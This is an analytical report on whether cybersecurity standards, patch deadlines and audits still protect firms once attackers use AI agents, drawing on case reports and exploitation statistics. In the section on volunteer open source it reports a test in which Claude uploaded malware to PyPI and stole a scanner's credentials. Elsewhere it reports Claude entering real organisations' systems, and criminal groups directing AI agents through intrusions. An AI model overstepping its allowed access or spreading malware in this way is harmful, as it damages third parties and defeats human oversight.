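| Cyber Resilience Act | "Without delay" | Regular tests | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix |

If a flaw appears at a random moment, the next check comes, on average, after half the interval between checks. That is about three and a half days under DORA's weekly scans, 45 days under quarterly scans and six months under yearly penetration tests. PCI DSS shortens some of these delays by requiring extra scans after significant changes, but a flaw can become known when the firm has changed nothing.

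Early reports mainly help other firms, which can look for the same attack. A warning within 24 hours is soon enough if attackers spread their attacks over several weeks, but too late if AI agents attack every victim on the first day.

### Which rules have changed because of AI?

One reason CISA gave for its new deadlines is that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". CISA (2026) also recommends its approach to organisations outside the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers of those services to adopt matching rules by 7 December. Agencies may also add the deadlines to other suppliers' contracts, because the directive requires them to review those contracts.

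The payment card standard is moving more slowly. Its current text dates from June 2024. PCI SSC began work on the next version by asking for comments between 3 June and 20 July 2026. The council's announcements included no new version by November, when *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026) introduced guidance on suppliers. The council has published advice about AI, but on other questions. One document covers assessors who use AI in their work, and another covers the safe use of AI systems in payment businesses.

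Visa, one of the council's founders, has already changed how it measures its own security. Its *Frontier AI* (2026) calls Mythos and similar models "a structural inflection point", and Visa now tracks the time from an AI's discovery of a weakness to a tested fix in its live systems. Merchants that accept Visa cards still have a month to install a critical fix.

The EU adopted NIS2 and DORA in 2022 and the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, before there were capable AI attackers. Where these laws require "appropriate" measures, a regulator could demand more without a new law, but the vague wording also makes it hard for firms to know what will satisfy the regulator.

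In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned firms not to wait, saying that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence. *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (Insurance Business, 2026) quotes their timetable as "Not years, it is months." The rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC reported began three months later. The agencies called cyber risk a responsibility of company leaders, but their joint statement doesn't change any firm's patch deadline.

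### How long does a compliant firm stay exposed?

The answer depends on how soon attackers start using a new flaw, and published measurements of this differ widely. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% of the flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication.

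Rapid7's figures, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, look much more alarming than Garrity's. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. Most of the difference is probably because Rapid7 (2026) examined newly disclosed, serious flaws, while Garrity's count also includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting years later.

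The security company Mandiant puts the mean time from a flaw's fix to its exploitation at minus seven days, compared with 63 days in 2018, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026). A few flaws exploited long before their fixes can make the mean negative even if attackers exploit most flaws afterward. For example, if they exploited one flaw 60 days before its fix and two others 10 and 29 days after theirs, the mean would also be minus seven.

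Suppose the fix comes out on the day the flaw is published, and a firm always uses all the time it is allowed. It then stays exposed for the following number of days after attacks begin:

| Time allowed | Attacks begin on publication day | After 5 days | After 80 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (strictest federal tier) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 days (old federal rule) | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 days (PCI DSS, critical) | 30 | 25 | 0 |
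| 60 days (PCI DSS example, high risk) | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| 90 days (PCI DSS example, other) | 90 | 85 | 10 |

Garrity also found that attackers used about 200 newly published flaws, about 40% of the 495, within 31 days of publication. A one-month deadline would therefore have been soon enough for roughly 60% of the flaws that attackers used. A three-day deadline could have raised this to at most 77%, since the remaining 23% were under attack by publication day. For those, a firm has to detect the intruder or limit the damage.

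These are times to the first known attack on anybody. Human attackers took longer to reach any particular firm, which was therefore safer than it would have been if they had attacked every firm at once. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms share a flaw and ten intruders together attack ten firms a day, with one attempt in ten succeeding. If the attacks begin on day five and every firm patches on day 30, the intruders breach 25 firms. With a 15-day deadline, they breach ten.

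AI agents that attack all 10,000 firms on day five breach 1,000 under either deadline. A shorter deadline prevents none of these breaches unless it makes firms patch before the exploit is ready. Real firms patch at different times, so the difference would be less abrupt, but halving a deadline still prevents far fewer breaches by a fast attacker than by a slow one.

The federal rule has a related weakness, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has exploited it. If CISA lists the flaw on the fifth day and an agency takes three days to install the fix, the agency remains exposed until the eighth day. An AI attacker could have reached every exposed system by then. CISA seems to have allowed for this, since it requires agencies to look for intruders as well as install the fix.

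Most organisations do not come close to these deadlines. CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median full repair took 43 days. Even federal agencies had limited reason to hurry, because the 2021 directive behind the catalogue did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

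### Patching by likelihood of attack

Firms can't install every fix at once, because each one needs testing and may break something. CISA therefore wants agencies to start with the flaws that attackers are most likely to target. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

This works if attackers are selective, and *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) explains why mass attackers should be. A new exploit is expensive to develop and an old one costs almost nothing to reuse, so an attacker keeps the old exploit until patching has removed enough victims to make a new one worth the expense.

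In their model, the number of vulnerable machines shrinks at a steady rate λ as owners patch. If upkeep and the attacker's preference for early income are left out, the gain from adding another exploit is

gain = r × n / λ − C

where C is the cost of developing it, r is the daily income from each machine, and n is the number of machines that the attacker's existing exploits can't already reach. If owners patch 90% of machines in six months, λ is about 1.3% a day and a machine stays vulnerable for 78 days on average. At an illustrative income of ten cents a day, it earns the attacker $7.80. An exploit that costs $50,000 then needs about 6,400 new machines to break even, while one that costs $500 needs 64.

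Allodi and colleagues tested their predictions on attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. They found that mass attackers generally used one exploit per software version. A second exploit for the same version reaches no new machines, so n is zero and the attacker loses C. Attackers also preferred flaws that were simple to exploit, and they changed exploits slowly. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the life of an exploit at two years.

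If C fell, the limit of one exploit per version would probably be the first to fail. The one clear exception in the data supports this. Attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, and the code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no extra work. A spare exploit becomes useful as soon as a defender blocks the first, which weakens the advice of Allodi and colleagues that blocking one known attack may be better than updating the software.

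The prediction that attackers are slow to switch exploits would probably fail too, because an attacker who pays $500 for an exploit has little reason to keep earning from an old one. Attackers would also favor simple flaws less, except where success depends on luck, such as how a machine happens to arrange its memory. They would still prefer flaws that give them full control, since those earn more, and would still use old exploits on unpatched machines. If exploits were free, the model would describe the all-powerful attacker it was meant to replace, who uses every flaw.

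The evidence for the model is fairly old, and the fit is loose. The researchers collected the records in 2013, and their main regression explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. They also mention another explanation, that very few people had the skill to write exploits, but AI would remove that limit as well.

So far attackers have become faster without becoming much less selective. Garrity found that the number of published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number newly known to be under attack rose only 10%. The number attacked within a month of publication was about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Patching the flaws most likely to be attacked first therefore still made sense in mid-2026. But the figures end before the rise the NCSC reported, and they include only detected attacks.

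CISA's four questions could also go out of date. Whether an attacker can automate every step of an exploit depends on the attacker's tools, since an AI agent, unlike a fixed script, can adapt to each system. CISA publishes an answer for each flaw. If it answers "no" because it assumes the attacker is using a script, that answer could give an agency too much time to fix the flaw.

### Controls that pass an audit

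Assessors can confirm that a firm has a control much more easily than they can confirm that it would stop a capable intruder. PCI DSS, for instance, requires an automated system to protect public websites. The assessor checks that the system is running, up to date, keeping logs and set to block attacks or raise alerts. The check does not require anyone to attack the site with an AI agent.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of AISI's own research platform that had the same defences as the live one but no real data. AI agents began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a way by combining five separate steps, for less than £150 in model fees. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route.

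A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials. Either system would satisfy a requirement to have one. The exercise suggests that the quality of monitoring matters more than its presence, but it provides little evidence about intruders who start outside the network, and one organisation's results may not apply to others.

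The five-step attack is also a problem for rules that rank flaws one at a time. A firm can meet every deadline and still leave open several minor flaws that add up to a serious one. The PCI DSS guidance includes a warning about this, but the firm decides whether to rank those flaws higher.

Some other standard controls have similar gaps. Software that recognises known malware is less useful once agents can rebuild that malware, and requiring a second proof of identity does little against sign-in tricks like GTG-20006's.

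### Approved cryptography

Standards usually require firms to encrypt data with algorithms from an approved list, and assessors check that they do. PCI DSS requires accepted algorithms with at least 112 bits of effective strength, which means that the best known attack would take about 2¹¹² steps. This assumes that attackers have no better method than the publicly known ones. If someone privately found a method that needed only 2⁸⁰ steps, the attack would take about four billion times fewer steps, and every firm using the algorithm would still pass its audit.

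On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that British officials considered the discovery new and valid and also saw no immediate threat.

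Neither a firm nor its assessor can tell from this whether the firm's encryption is affected. Secrecy gives defenders time, but approved lists can't yet reflect what the two companies know. Bloomingbit (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

Firms already had a reason to replace much of today's public-key cryptography, because a large quantum computer could break it. NIST approved its first replacements in 2024, and a draft plan from that year would withdraw the older methods in stages between 2030 and 2035. That timetable was based on progress in quantum hardware, but an AI would not need new hardware to discover a better attack. The two companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks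 to "immediately accelerate" theirs.

The security of the replacements also depends on nobody finding a better mathematical attack. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on some structured-lattice problems, which an internal Claude model had found. These problems belong to the same broad family as those behind two of the new standards. The attack would need a quantum computer, and a panel of cryptographers found that it does not break either standard. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. The companies say that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the new US standards either, so changing to them is still the best advice. PCI DSS requires firms to review their cryptography once a year and to have a plan for replacing it. A firm that keeps this plan up to date can act before the approved list changes.

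### Does compliance prevent breaches?

One argument for compliance is that patching a flaw stops both people and machines from exploiting it, including the agents that the NCSC saw exploiting familiar weaknesses. Basic controls also make mass attacks less profitable. If they cut an attacker's success rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, each success costs the attacker ten times as much.

According to British government figures, organisations with Cyber Essentials, a basic certificate that requires fixes for serious flaws within 14 days, make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without it. The certificate may explain part of that difference, but some must come from the kind of firm that applies, since careful managers are more likely both to seek a certificate and to avoid a breach. The figure also mostly reflects attacks by humans.

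Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined over ten years had fully complied with PCI DSS when they were breached. It also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing their assessment. If compliance had no effect on the risk of a breach, the chance of finding no compliant company among even 20 breached ones would be about 0.1%. But investigators examine a breached company much more thoroughly than assessors examine one that hasn't been breached, and with hundreds of requirements to check, they will nearly always find one the company didn't meet.

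The American retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Within about three months, intruders had stolen the details of some 40 million cards. They got in with a supplier's credentials, and Target's security software raised alerts that staff did not act on. Target had suitable security software and a recent certificate, but neither ensured that anyone would respond in time.

Insurance disputes show that firms often lack controls they were supposed to have. Insurance Business cites the security company SentinelOne's figure that insurers deny more than 40% of cyber claims, mostly because of missing controls or late notification. SentinelOne sells security products, so it benefits if firms seem badly protected. But Verizon's 43-day median also suggests that firms fall short, since PCI DSS allows only 30 days for a critical fix. For many firms, meeting the existing deadline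 would shorten their exposure to AI attackers by about two weeks.

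## Which systems are least protected for their new level of risk?

Standards and deadlines help only where somebody has to meet them. Many systems have no patch deadline, bounty or insurer, and this did little harm while few people could afford to attack them by hand. Three questions help identify the systems that AI attackers now threaten most: whether the cost of human labour protected the system, whether AI agents remove that cost, and whether any bounty, premium or rule now rewards somebody for protecting it.

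If the answers are yes, yes and no, the system is probably underprotected for its new level of risk. The answer to the first question is no for a large bank, because skilled criminals always had a reason to attack it, so it already pays for serious defences. The test is about costs and doesn't show whether anyone has attacked yet, which the last column of the table covers.

| System | Did labour costs protect it? | Do agents remove the cost? | Does anything reward protection? | Losses to AI attackers so far |
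|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-used or abandoned products | Yes | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly inferred from cost |
| Small organisations | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Some intrusions |
| Volunteer-run open source | Partly | Yes, for finding flaws | Less than before | Accidental intrusions |
| Exposed passwords and keys | Partly | Yes | Partly | Well documented |
| Suppliers with many clients | Partly | Yes | Yes, but too little | Well documented |
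| Data already stolen | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all | Privacy losses; blackmail inferred |
| AI developers | Partly | Partly | Yes, but too little | Intrusions, but no theft of weights |

Little-used products and stolen data do worst on the test, but the best evidence of loss is for exposed keys and suppliers. This may be partly because large breaches attract investigators, while someone robbed through an obscure browser add-on may never find out how it happened.

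### Little-used and abandoned products

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI could find flaws in software that few people use. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity.

The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per high-severity flaw. Carlini and colleagues still thought the attack was unprofitable. The flaws were cross-site scripting, a common type that lets an attacker run code inside a web page someone else is viewing. Companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of $501 for such flaws. If value rose in proportion to the number of users, a flaw in an extension with 1,000 users would be worth 50 cents at most.

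But bounties are a poor guide to what an attacker can earn. One extension loaded its settings from a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone who bought the domain could have inserted code into pages that the extension's users opened, such as a bank's website, the example Claude gave. A single theft of $270 would have covered the cost of searching all 200 extensions, not counting the cost of getting the money out.

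The human checking probably cost more than the model. At half an hour per report and $100 an hour, checking 54 reports would cost $2,700 in labour, ten times the model's fees. Claude could not yet build and test the exploits itself, but agents have since taken over much of that work. In spring 2026, a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Claude helped write and debug the exploit and set up a test system for it in the same session. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites. Because WordPress is so widely used, this case is evidence of what agents can do, but not of attacks on obscure products.

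Carlini and colleagues reported the extension flaws to the developers, but only one replied and issued a fix. A patch deadline is useless when nobody maintains the product, and the flaw stays open for as long as people use it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers to provide security updates for at least five years, but its main duties apply to products put on the market from December 2027, so it won't help people who own a camera that its maker abandoned in 2024.

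The cost of human labour protected old devices less than it protected obscure software, because an unsupported router may have hundreds of thousands of owners, enough to repay the cost of writing a script to attack it. As Carlini and colleagues explain, criminals mostly use hacked devices to flood websites with traffic, because an internet connection is the one thing all the devices share. An AI agent could instead find out what each device can do and, if it has a camera, turn it on and watch for something worth money.

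The researchers didn't build that attack. The Russian-speaking espionage group GTG-20006 has since used flaws in camera-streaming services to access victims' live video, but it was seeking intelligence. The idea that criminals will work through ordinary people's abandoned devices is still an inference from cost.

Counting a product's users may also understate its value to attackers. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter through neglected components and move on to more sensitive parts of the same system. A forgotten device in a hospital, for example, could give attackers a way into other systems on the hospital's network.

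### Small organisations

Attackers' labour costs mainly protected the smallest public-sector organisations, such as a clinic with five staff or a village council. Ransomware gangs have attacked larger ones, such as hospitals and city governments, for years.

Attacking such places now costs much less than it did. *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026) describes an autumn campaign in which AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies. Some successful intrusions cost about $50. Roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded, close to the one in ten assumed in the earlier examples. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) attributes what appears to be the same campaign to one criminal.

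If a successful break-in costs an attacker $50, that expense would protect almost nobody, though the cost of getting paid might still protect some targets. The victims were "major companies", according to Harrison Dupré's headline, so the campaign is better evidence that break-ins are cheap than that attackers are turning to small targets.

GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, went after 42 organisations, including European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. The stolen data included donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. This attacker did not need to get paid. A think tank that had correctly judged itself too poor to interest a professional criminal would still have been exposed to someone who disliked its politics and could use AI to do the work of a team. At one victim, the intruder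 also tampered with the backups so that restoring them would reinfect its systems. Recovering from that is especially hard for an organisation without technical staff.

Small organisations may not notice an intruder. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Two of them told Anthropic they had not previously detected the activity, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic did not name the organisations, so they may have been large, but a clinic with no security team would be unlikely to detect an intruder more reliably.

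None of this is direct evidence about clinics or councils. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that attacked about 50 organisations, some in healthcare. The successful intrusions Anthropic describes were at an education company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic argues that cheaper attacks make "previously marginal targets viable", but it found that people still chose the targets. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters", which suggests that attacks still need some human attention.

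More frequent attacks can quickly make a small organisation's security budget too low. Take a clinic that would lose $300,000 in a breach, and suppose an attack would succeed 40% of the time. With the productivity of spending used in the earlier Gordon and Loeb examples, its best budget depends heavily on how likely an attack is:

| Chance of being attacked | Best security budget |
|---|---|
| 5% | $0 |
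| 20% | $5,500 |
| 50% | $14,500 |

The clinic could have been right to spend nothing for years and still be badly wrong today.

Few outside pressures would push small organisations to improve their security. Small firms are often underinsured and rarely run bug bounties. The EU's NIS2 law generally leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover, and lets each country decide whether to include local government. American health privacy rules do cover small clinics. The payment card standard also applies to clinics that take cards, but it is meant to protect card numbers and does much less for patients' records.

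### Open-source software maintained by volunteers

Popular open-source code has always been worth attacking, since a flaw in a library such as curl could expose millions of systems. Its protection was the many hours an expert needed to find a serious flaw. AI can now find such flaws with little expert effort, and maintainers can't fix them fast enough.

Meanwhile, the Internet Bug Bounty has paused, and curl no longer pays for vulnerability reports. Insurance doesn't replace these rewards as an incentive. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, so volunteers have no reason to insure against users' losses.

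Users of open-source code have a reason to pay for repairs, but each gains too little to pay for one alone. Suppose 10,000 firms use a library, and a flaw in it costs each an expected $100. A $5,000 repair would save them $1 million in total, but no firm acting alone would spend $5,000 to save $100. The Cyber Resilience Act will partly solve this by placing duties on companies that sell products containing open-source code, while largely exempting unpaid volunteers.

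One of Anthropic's tests showed how quickly malicious code can spread through the free services that programmers share. Claude created an email address and registered an account on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, then uploaded malware. According to Sophos, the package stayed up for about an hour and 15 real systems downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to analyse them. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner and used them to spread through the company's network.

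No criminal planned this, and nobody had tampered with an existing project. A deliberate attacker could do more damage by adding malicious code to a component that firms already trust. The maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's tests protected every firm that used the project. The claim that criminals could cause large losses through volunteer-run software is still mainly an inference, although the accidents have shown that harm can spread this way.

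### Passwords and keys left in public

Developers sometimes put passwords or access keys inside an app so it can connect to an online service. Anyone who downloads the app can take it apart and look for them.

A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps using ten rented cloud machines and TruffleHog, a program that recognises keys. The system sorted the keys it verified into more than 100 types and sent them to a Telegram group. At ten minutes per app, one person would need 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years, to search them all.

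An ordinary script could have done much of that search years ago, without AI agents. The human labour needed for the next step protected these systems. Each key opens a different service with its own commands and data, and someone had to work out what an attacker could do with it. Operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. Anthropic found that they often gave an agent a general goal, such as using a particular organisation's credential, and let it study the system, write the necessary programs and keep trying.

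Exposed keys have already led to losses. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions in Anthropic's report began with compromised credentials. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who also used a group of agents. Compromising even 2,000 credentials in six hours would mean more than five a minute.

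A stolen key to an AI service is especially useful to an attacker because the victim pays for the AI usage, so each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing until somebody notices. The AI company's records also link the activity to the key's rightful owner. GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

Owners have some reason to look for exposed keys. Many bounty programmes pay for leaked credentials within their scope, and the payment card standard restricts passwords in source code. These incentives don't apply to the many small apps that have no bounty and handle no card data. The developer of such an app may also lose very little if the key opens a client's system.

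This gap should be cheaper to close than most, because a firm can run the same scan on its own apps. But cancelling an exposed key is sometimes harder than finding it. If every installed copy of an app relies on the same key, cancelling it breaks the app for anyone who hasn't updated, so a developer may be tempted to wait.

### Suppliers that hold access to many clients

Human attackers always had good reason to break into a supplier that held the data of 200 firms, but the labour required limited what they could do once inside. If sorting through each firm's data took four hours, one person would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to get through all 200, which would give the supplier plenty of time to notice.

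The ShinyHunters affiliate that took data belonging to about 200 of one software provider's customers worked much faster. After that theft, it copied a store of login sessions containing more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work like digital passes, for the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of the work, which took about 34 hours, or roughly one set a minute.

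In a separate attack, an intruder used a cross-site scripting flaw at one software vendor to take data from thousands of client organisations. The intruder used Claude to understand the vendor's systems and build tools for exporting data in bulk. At another software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A weekly scan, or an analyst who reads the alerts on Monday, could easily miss an attack that short.

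Some victims don't know that the supplier exists and can't check its security. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to its servers, where it tried to install malware on their phones and laptops.

Unlike the owners of abandoned products, suppliers face commercial pressure to protect their systems. Business customers ask for SOC 2 reports, and the EU's financial rules make banks examine their technology suppliers. But the incentive can be too small, because a breach also harms the supplier's clients. Suppose a breach would cost a supplier $1 million and each of its 200 clients $100,000, and an attack has a 10% chance of success. Under the assumptions of the earlier Gordon and Loeb example, the supplier's best security budget is about $21,600 if it counts only its own loss. If it also counted its clients' combined losses of $20 million,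 the best budget would be about $134,900, more than six times as much.

Extortion narrows this gap slightly. Criminals who breach a supplier often threaten to publish its customers' data unless the supplier pays, so the supplier has a stake in some of the customers' potential loss. But the supplier can refuse to pay, and it will probably never have to cover the full $20 million.

### Data that thieves already hold

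When a thief stole a company's email, most of the contents used to stay safe because nobody would read them. Reading half a million messages at ten seconds each would take nearly 1,400 hours.

Carlini and colleagues tested how far AI changes this, using about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords:

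| Method | Passwords found | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional scanning tool | Just over 300 | Just under 70% | $1.50 |
| AI model | More than 600 | More than 95% | $60–100 |

Precision is the share of the results that really were passwords. The researchers calculated that the AI was the better choice if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. They warn that people send fewer passwords by email today, so the exact numbers matter less than the comparison.

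The conventional tool also depended heavily on language. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the tool found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions. The AI's results stayed within 6% across all the languages tested. A company with records in Bengali has probably lost some protection it once had from criminals with English-language tools.

Blackmail requires understanding what people wrote. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people the employee corresponded with. It correctly identified that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Analysing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000, for example, would be only $20 per employee, but a blackmailer who found just one usable secret would need to get more than $3,000 from that person to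 profit.

Cheaper models quickly change that calculation. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 and was better at finding the passwords. If the cost of searching for secrets fell by the same factor, to $30, a blackmailer could profit from a single small payment. The criminal could also search files stolen years ago, without breaking in again.

Criminals have already used AI to make old data more harmful. GTG-50029 combined tens of millions of records from earlier breaches with newly stolen ones and matched them by identity and phone number. It then published a service for searching by name for people connected with a political movement. A ShinyHunters affiliate built a searchable collection of several French datasets, including about 400,000 telecom records with bank account details.

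These privacy losses are real, but they come from AI-written software that joined tables of data, whereas in the Enron experiment the AI read and understood people's emails. Anthropic's cases don't show criminals using AI to read individuals' emails and blackmail them, so that threat is still inferred from cost.

Of the systems in the table, stolen data has the weakest incentives for protection. A company can lower its future losses by deleting records it no longer needs, and European privacy law bars it from keeping personal data longer than necessary. But once somebody has copied the data, no bounty or patch can get it back. By the time an agent reads the files, the company may already have paid its investigators and settled its lawsuits, and the people named in the files bear whatever harm follows.

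### AI developers and their model weights

Spies have always had a reason to spend heavily on stealing a leading AI model, so the cost of human labour protected developers mainly from poorer attackers. That protection is weakening. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual scale for measuring this kind of security, with five levels defined by the attacker a developer could resist. It also considers 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to Irregular's summary, which has the same title. In *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. *SL5 Standard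 for AI Security* describes level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

The levels refer to types of attacker, so a developer's level can fall even if its defences stay the same. If AI lets a criminal gang do what previously took a government, defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet it.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems, but said they had not reached source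 code, model weights or customers' conversations.

The 12 hours may leave out part of the effort. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to the suppliers' products. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Both companies have a stake in how the result is seen, since Cathedral is a security company valued at $1.4 billion and benefits if the result looks dramatic, while Anthropic benefits if it looks modest. Even by Anthropic's account, the suppliers' software was easier to break into than Anthropic's.

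The incident doesn't establish Anthropic's level on the RAND scale, which concerns the weights. Developers have other valuable secrets, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the methods and know-how that make models better. These are spread across documents, code and conversations, and a thief can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Internal messages about advanced models are an obvious place to look. A company that makes personnel software has little reason to plan for spies who want such messages, since an AI developer probably pays it no more than any other customer of the same size.

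Criminals have also started trying to break into AI companies. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that used to rob hotel booking sites, attacked about 30 of them in roughly four days, reusing one successful method with small changes. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. In April, unauthorised users did reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said this had required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". Anthropic could close that access once it found out, but a developer can't take back stolen weights.

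Developers already have strong reasons to protect their models' weights, which are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors. The EU's AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. But if thieves use a stolen model without its safeguards to attack other people, the harm to those victims isn't part of the developer's own loss.

That harm depends partly on how long the thieves would otherwise have had to wait for a comparable model. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a theft gives criminals that much of a head start. Developers use the same months to give defenders early access to find and fix flaws, so a theft could cancel most of the benefit of a restricted release. In the incidents at Anthropic, outsiders obtained business records and temporary use of a model. The case for spending more to protect weights therefore rests on the harm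 a theft could cause, not on losses from these incidents.

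## Does AI help defenders enough to justify today's prices?

Much of the case for spending more on security, at AI developers and clinics alike, rests on attacks that could happen. An insurer or finance director who has left prices alone can reply that prices should follow losses and that defenders have AI too. If AI helps defenders find and fix flaws about as much as it helps attackers exploit them, keeping prices flat may be correct.

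### How many flaws do attackers use?

The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. But attackers are known to have used only about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share has held steady. Among flaws that AI discovered, the share was 1% in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping research more than attacks.

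Even if attackers use the same share of flaws, though, they use twice as many when the total doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would have used about 670 of the flaws from 2025. VulnCheck's catalogue already lists 1,363 for 2026.

It is harder to say whether the number really doubled. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives 422 for 2025, but that covers only flaws published that year, and the 1,363 may include older ones. An August podcast from Open Source Security (2026), with VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, reported that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year. Garrity counted 495 in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, had 674 after eight months, or 84 a month, so the two counts seem to cover much the same thing.

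To get from 674 to 1,363 by mid-November, the catalogues would have had to add about 275 flaws a month, more than three times the earlier pace. That would fit the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has reported since September. But some of the jump may reflect delays in listing, because the catalogues date each flaw from when they added it, which can be long after the attacks began.

The steady share of vulnerabilities that are exploited is also less reassuring than it looks. Zero Day Clock does not divide the exploited count by the total, partly because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers, which raises the total without making anyone less safe. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some of the growth comes from clearing old backlogs. If the total grew for these reasons, the exploited share should have fallen, but it stayed steady.

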